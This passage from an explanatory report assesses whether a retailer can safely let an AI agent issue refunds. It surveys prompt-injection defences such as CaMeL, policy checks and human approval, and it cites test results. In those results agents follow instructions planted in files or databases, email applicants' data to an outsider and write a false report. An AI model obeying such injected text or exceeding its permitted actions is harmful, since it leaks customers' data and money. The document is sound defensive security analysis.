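CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates untrusted text from decisions more thoroughly. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One language model sees the user's request but no outside content, and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the outside content but has no tools and can only return values, such as a name or an email address. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks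 these records and allows or denies the call.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. The plan is to read the channel, extract the address and send the message. An attacker who posts in the channel cannot add a step, because the model that writes the plan never reads his post. He might still trick the model that extracts the address into returning his own instead of Bob's. A policy that blocks messages to addresses from untrusted sources would stop this, but it would also block a message to Bob's real address until somebody confirmed it.

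*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, points out that CaMeL depends on a trustworthy request and correct policies. In one test in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policy checks switched off, the agent wrote a plan to do so, and the attack in the file succeeded.

This limits what CaMeL can do for the refund agent. It would help when an honest customer asks a question and the agent reads a planted review, but it would also trust a request written by a dishonest customer. CaMeL also applies its policies to each tool call as it happens, as Nikolaou and colleagues note, so tracking a daily total requires a separate counter in the payment system.

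Combining protected agents creates another gap. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. CaMeL protected each agent individually. The coordinator put text from the database into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

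Peters-Gill and colleagues then tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never when the agents also passed instructions and data to each other through separate channels. These attacks did not adapt to the defence. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn against reading this as general robustness.

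### How well simple policy checks work

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* compared simpler limits in a test environment with 13 tasks and 12 tools. A program outside the model decided whether to allow each action before it ran. The weakest version checked only whether the tool was on an approved list, and it would have let through 27 of 33 working attack variants. Basic checks on the details of each action would have let through 18, and more careful checks 6. The strictest version, which allowed only the actions that the user's task required and stopped confidential data from leaving, would have let through one.

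The researchers then tested two small open models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 156 attacks per defence. Under the strictest checks, the smaller model attempted what the attacker wanted in 64% of cases and the larger in 84%, but only 1.3% and 7.7% of attacks succeeded. All the successes came from one task, in which the attacker got the agent to write a false pressure report. Permission checks cannot catch this, because the agent was allowed to write the report and only its content was false.

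These results are weak evidence of how often a leading commercial model would obey an attacker. The models were very small, the attacks were static, and the strictest checks used the same definition of an authorised action as the scoring, so the test design partly explains the low attack success rates. Correctly written checks should also stop a larger model from taking an action they forbid, however persuasive the attacker is.

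The retailer can test its limits without having to trick the agent. *Bounded Agents* (2026) assumes that the model is already compromised and inserts the malicious tool call directly. The retailer could likewise bypass the agent and send its payment system forbidden requests, such as a second refund on the same order or a payment to a new card. The payment system is conventional software, so it should refuse the same request every time.

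Limits that act in advance also matter because monitoring often comes too late. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* reports on the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), an assessment of 100 commercial and public agents in the second quarter of 2026. AIRQ found that 38% complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly respond. Another 37% keep good logs but score poorly on the defences that prevent or limit harm. AIRQ could independently verify only 17% of the defence credits it assigned. Because it relied on public evidence, some of the unverified defences may work well, but a buyer cannot assume so.

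### What limits cost and how they fail

Limits can make general-purpose agents much less useful. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* cites CaMeL's original result of 77% of tasks solved in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended system. On a benchmark of industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found an average loss of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and 13.4 points for the two strongest.

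*SecureClaw* (2026) compares its own system with Progent and a version of CaMeL adapted to run in the test. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29.9% of ordinary tasks. Progent and SecureClaw each completed 60.8%, but Progent let 24 attacks through and SecureClaw let four through. These differences show that the loss in ordinary task completion depends heavily on the model and the set-up.

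Strict checks reduce task completion less for narrow agents. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, the larger model completed 99% of ordinary tasks both with and without the strictest checks. The smaller model improved from 50% to 71% with them, because they blocked the unauthorised actions it often took even without an attacker.

The refund agent is also narrow, so the retailer can calculate what its limits cost. Suppose it gets 15 honest claims a day that need no proof. The payment system handles ten, and an employee spends six minutes on each of the other five. That takes half an hour a day, which costs about £2,700 a year at £15 an hour.

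Another objection is that people who approve an agent's actions soon stop reading them. Even an alert approver gives weak protection against a persistent attacker. If the approver has a 90% chance of catching each bad request, independently of the others, an attacker has a 19% chance of getting at least one approved in two attempts, and a 90% chance in 22.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* simulated this problem. Its approver initially caught 90% of bad requests, but became less reliable as its workload grew and requests were repeated. When approval was the only defence, a fully compromised agent always got a severe action through eventually. Automatically refusing everything after two approval requests reduced the agent's success rate to 37.4%, and doing so after one reduced it to 17.3%. With the strictest policy checks in front of the approver, no severe action got through.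 No people took part, so these figures depend on assumptions about the approver, but the simple calculation above leads to the same general conclusion.

Approval therefore works best for a few important decisions, once limits have ruled out the worst actions. The retailer should show approvers the order record instead of the agent's summary, which an attacker may have influenced. It should also add staged frauds to the queue to measure how many its staff catch.

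An attacker can get around a limit on each customer by using many accounts. A total limit of £500 a day applies however many accounts are used, but somebody could use it up every morning, and then all 15 honest claims would go to staff. Staff would spend an hour and a half a day on those claims and customers would be annoyed, but that is much better than an unlimited loss.

A badly designed limit can help an attacker. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, a summary of a report by the security organisation OWASP, describes a flaw in the coding tool Cursor, which ran commands on an approved list without asking. An attacker who tampered with Cursor's working environment could make those commands do something else, and Cursor would still run them automatically. The refund limits could fail similarly if, for example, an attacker could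 change the card on an order before asking for the refund.

### Whether a measured attack rate can justify high-stakes access

Security agencies and developers disagree about how much weight to give a measured attack success rate, and the agencies are stricter. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance, published in Australia as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also recommends that people approve high-impact actions in advance and that, until tests and standards mature, organisations put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

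The guidance gives no attack success rate that would justify more access. One reason is doubt about the tests, whose results can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. The Australian Signals Directorate gave individuals similar advice in August 2026, after an incident that it linked to an agent's misaligned goals.

Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA and the security firm Lakera, argue in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* that an agent's risks need to be measured because they emerge from the interaction of its models, tools and data and are hard to predict. Their method uses other AI systems to attack the agent in an isolated environment, adds layers of defence, and measures again. They recorded about 2,600 security test runs on NVIDIA's research assistant without defences and the same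 number with them. They intend the results to support decisions about large-scale deployment.

This approach finds weaknesses that nobody anticipated and shows which defences are worth keeping. Companies give employees access to money and data even though fraudsters sometimes deceive them, so demanding zero risk from agents would hold agents to a stricter standard than people.

An acceptably low success rate is hard to demonstrate when a single successful attack could cause a very large loss. Suppose an agent could transfer £5 million to a supplier, and no attack succeeded in 100 test scenarios. The true success rate could still be 3%, which would mean an expected loss of £150,000 for each determined attacker. To reduce that to £1,500, the company would have to show a success rate below 0.03%. This would take 10,000 scenarios without a successful attack, and up to 3 million attack sessions.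 The result would still apply to only one kind of attacker.

Layered defences lower the rate, but it is hard to know by how much. If two layers each stopped 97% of attacks independently, only 0.09% would get past both. But layers that rely on similar models are unlikely to be independent. The vending machine's two agents, for example, accepted the same forged papers. The comparison with human employees is also limited, because every copy of an agent has the same weakness, whereas a trick that works on one clerk may fail on the next.

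The agencies are therefore right about large or irreversible losses, where no attack test that a company could realistically run would be enough. Measured rates are useful where hard limits already keep the loss small, because staff can use the rates to judge how often they will have to deal with an attack. The two sides also agree more than their advice suggests. OpenAI, for example, tells businesses that authorisation and policy controls must keep working even when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. Hard limits can also make a dangerous task low-risk. A refund agent with unlimited access to payments would fall outside the agencies' advice, but capping its losses at £500 a day may bring it within that advice.

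### An owner, an expiry date and reasons to look again

The manager whose budget pays for refunds should own the financial risk, but someone else should own the risk to customers' data, because that manager is not harmed if a customer's address leaks. The joint guidance also tells organisations to define risk ownership in their policies.

An approval should expire after 90 days. AIRQ recommends quarterly audits, partly because a product with few known flaws may not have attracted researchers yet. When the approval expires, the payment system should stop automatic refunds for claims without a warehouse scan until the owners renew the approval, because otherwise it could continue indefinitely without anyone reviewing it.

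A review should happen sooner if the agent gets a new model, tool, or source of content, or if someone publicly describes an attack input that works. A change in attackers' abilities matters just as much. When a clearly stronger open model appears, testers should use it to attack the 20 scenarios where earlier attacks came closest to success. If it succeeds in any scenario where earlier attacks failed, they should repeat the whole test.

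The joint guidance also recommends expanding an agent's access in stages and being ready to reduce it again. The retailer could start with a limit of £100 a day and raise it only after staff have shown they notice simulated frauds. Similarly, payment providers in the EU lose an exemption from strong authentication if fraud rises too far.

### The decision on the refund agent

The retailer has rebuilt the payment system, retrained the agent and repeated the tests. The table shows the results and the conditions the retailer set in advance.

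| Part of the criterion | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | No improper refund in 30,000 representative conversations | None |
| Named attacker: improper refunds | Success in at most 10 of 100 scenarios, with 300 attempts each | 8 |
| Named attacker: other customers' data or cards | No success in 100 scenarios, with 300 attempts each | None |
| Cost and gain | If the attack pays, assume that it will happen | £70 to gain up to £1,500, so assume it |
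| Hard limits | The payment system refuses every forbidden request sent to it directly | All refused |
| Detection | Staff notice all of 30 staged frauds within three days | All noticed |
| Loss from one attack | At most £2,000 if staff notice within three days | £1,500 |
| Approval | Named owners, 90 days, written triggers for review | Signed |

A successful attacker can take £500 a day for three days, or £1,500 in total. If staff confirm two such attacks within the 90 days, the agent can no longer approve refunds without a warehouse scan. The two attacks would cost £3,000, and accidental refunds at the permitted rate would add £1,200 over the 90 days, for a total loss of £4,200.

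This total depends on staff noticing each attack in time. Catching all thirty staged frauds is still consistent with a true miss rate of about 10%, and a real thief may be subtler than the staged ones. The finance department therefore checks all refunds without a warehouse scan against courier records every 30 days. If staff notice nothing before that check, the thief takes 30 × £500, or £15,000. The owner has to confirm in writing that the business could absorb that loss, and that a one in ten chance of losing more than £2,000 to an attack is acceptable. If not, halving the daily limit would halve both the £1,500 and the £15,000.

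On these terms, the decision is to accept the risk for 90 days. The decision would be to reject it if the daily limit applied only to each account, if the agent could open other customers' records, or if nobody checked the refunds. In any of those cases, the agent could still talk to customers and prepare refunds, but an employee would have to approve each payment.
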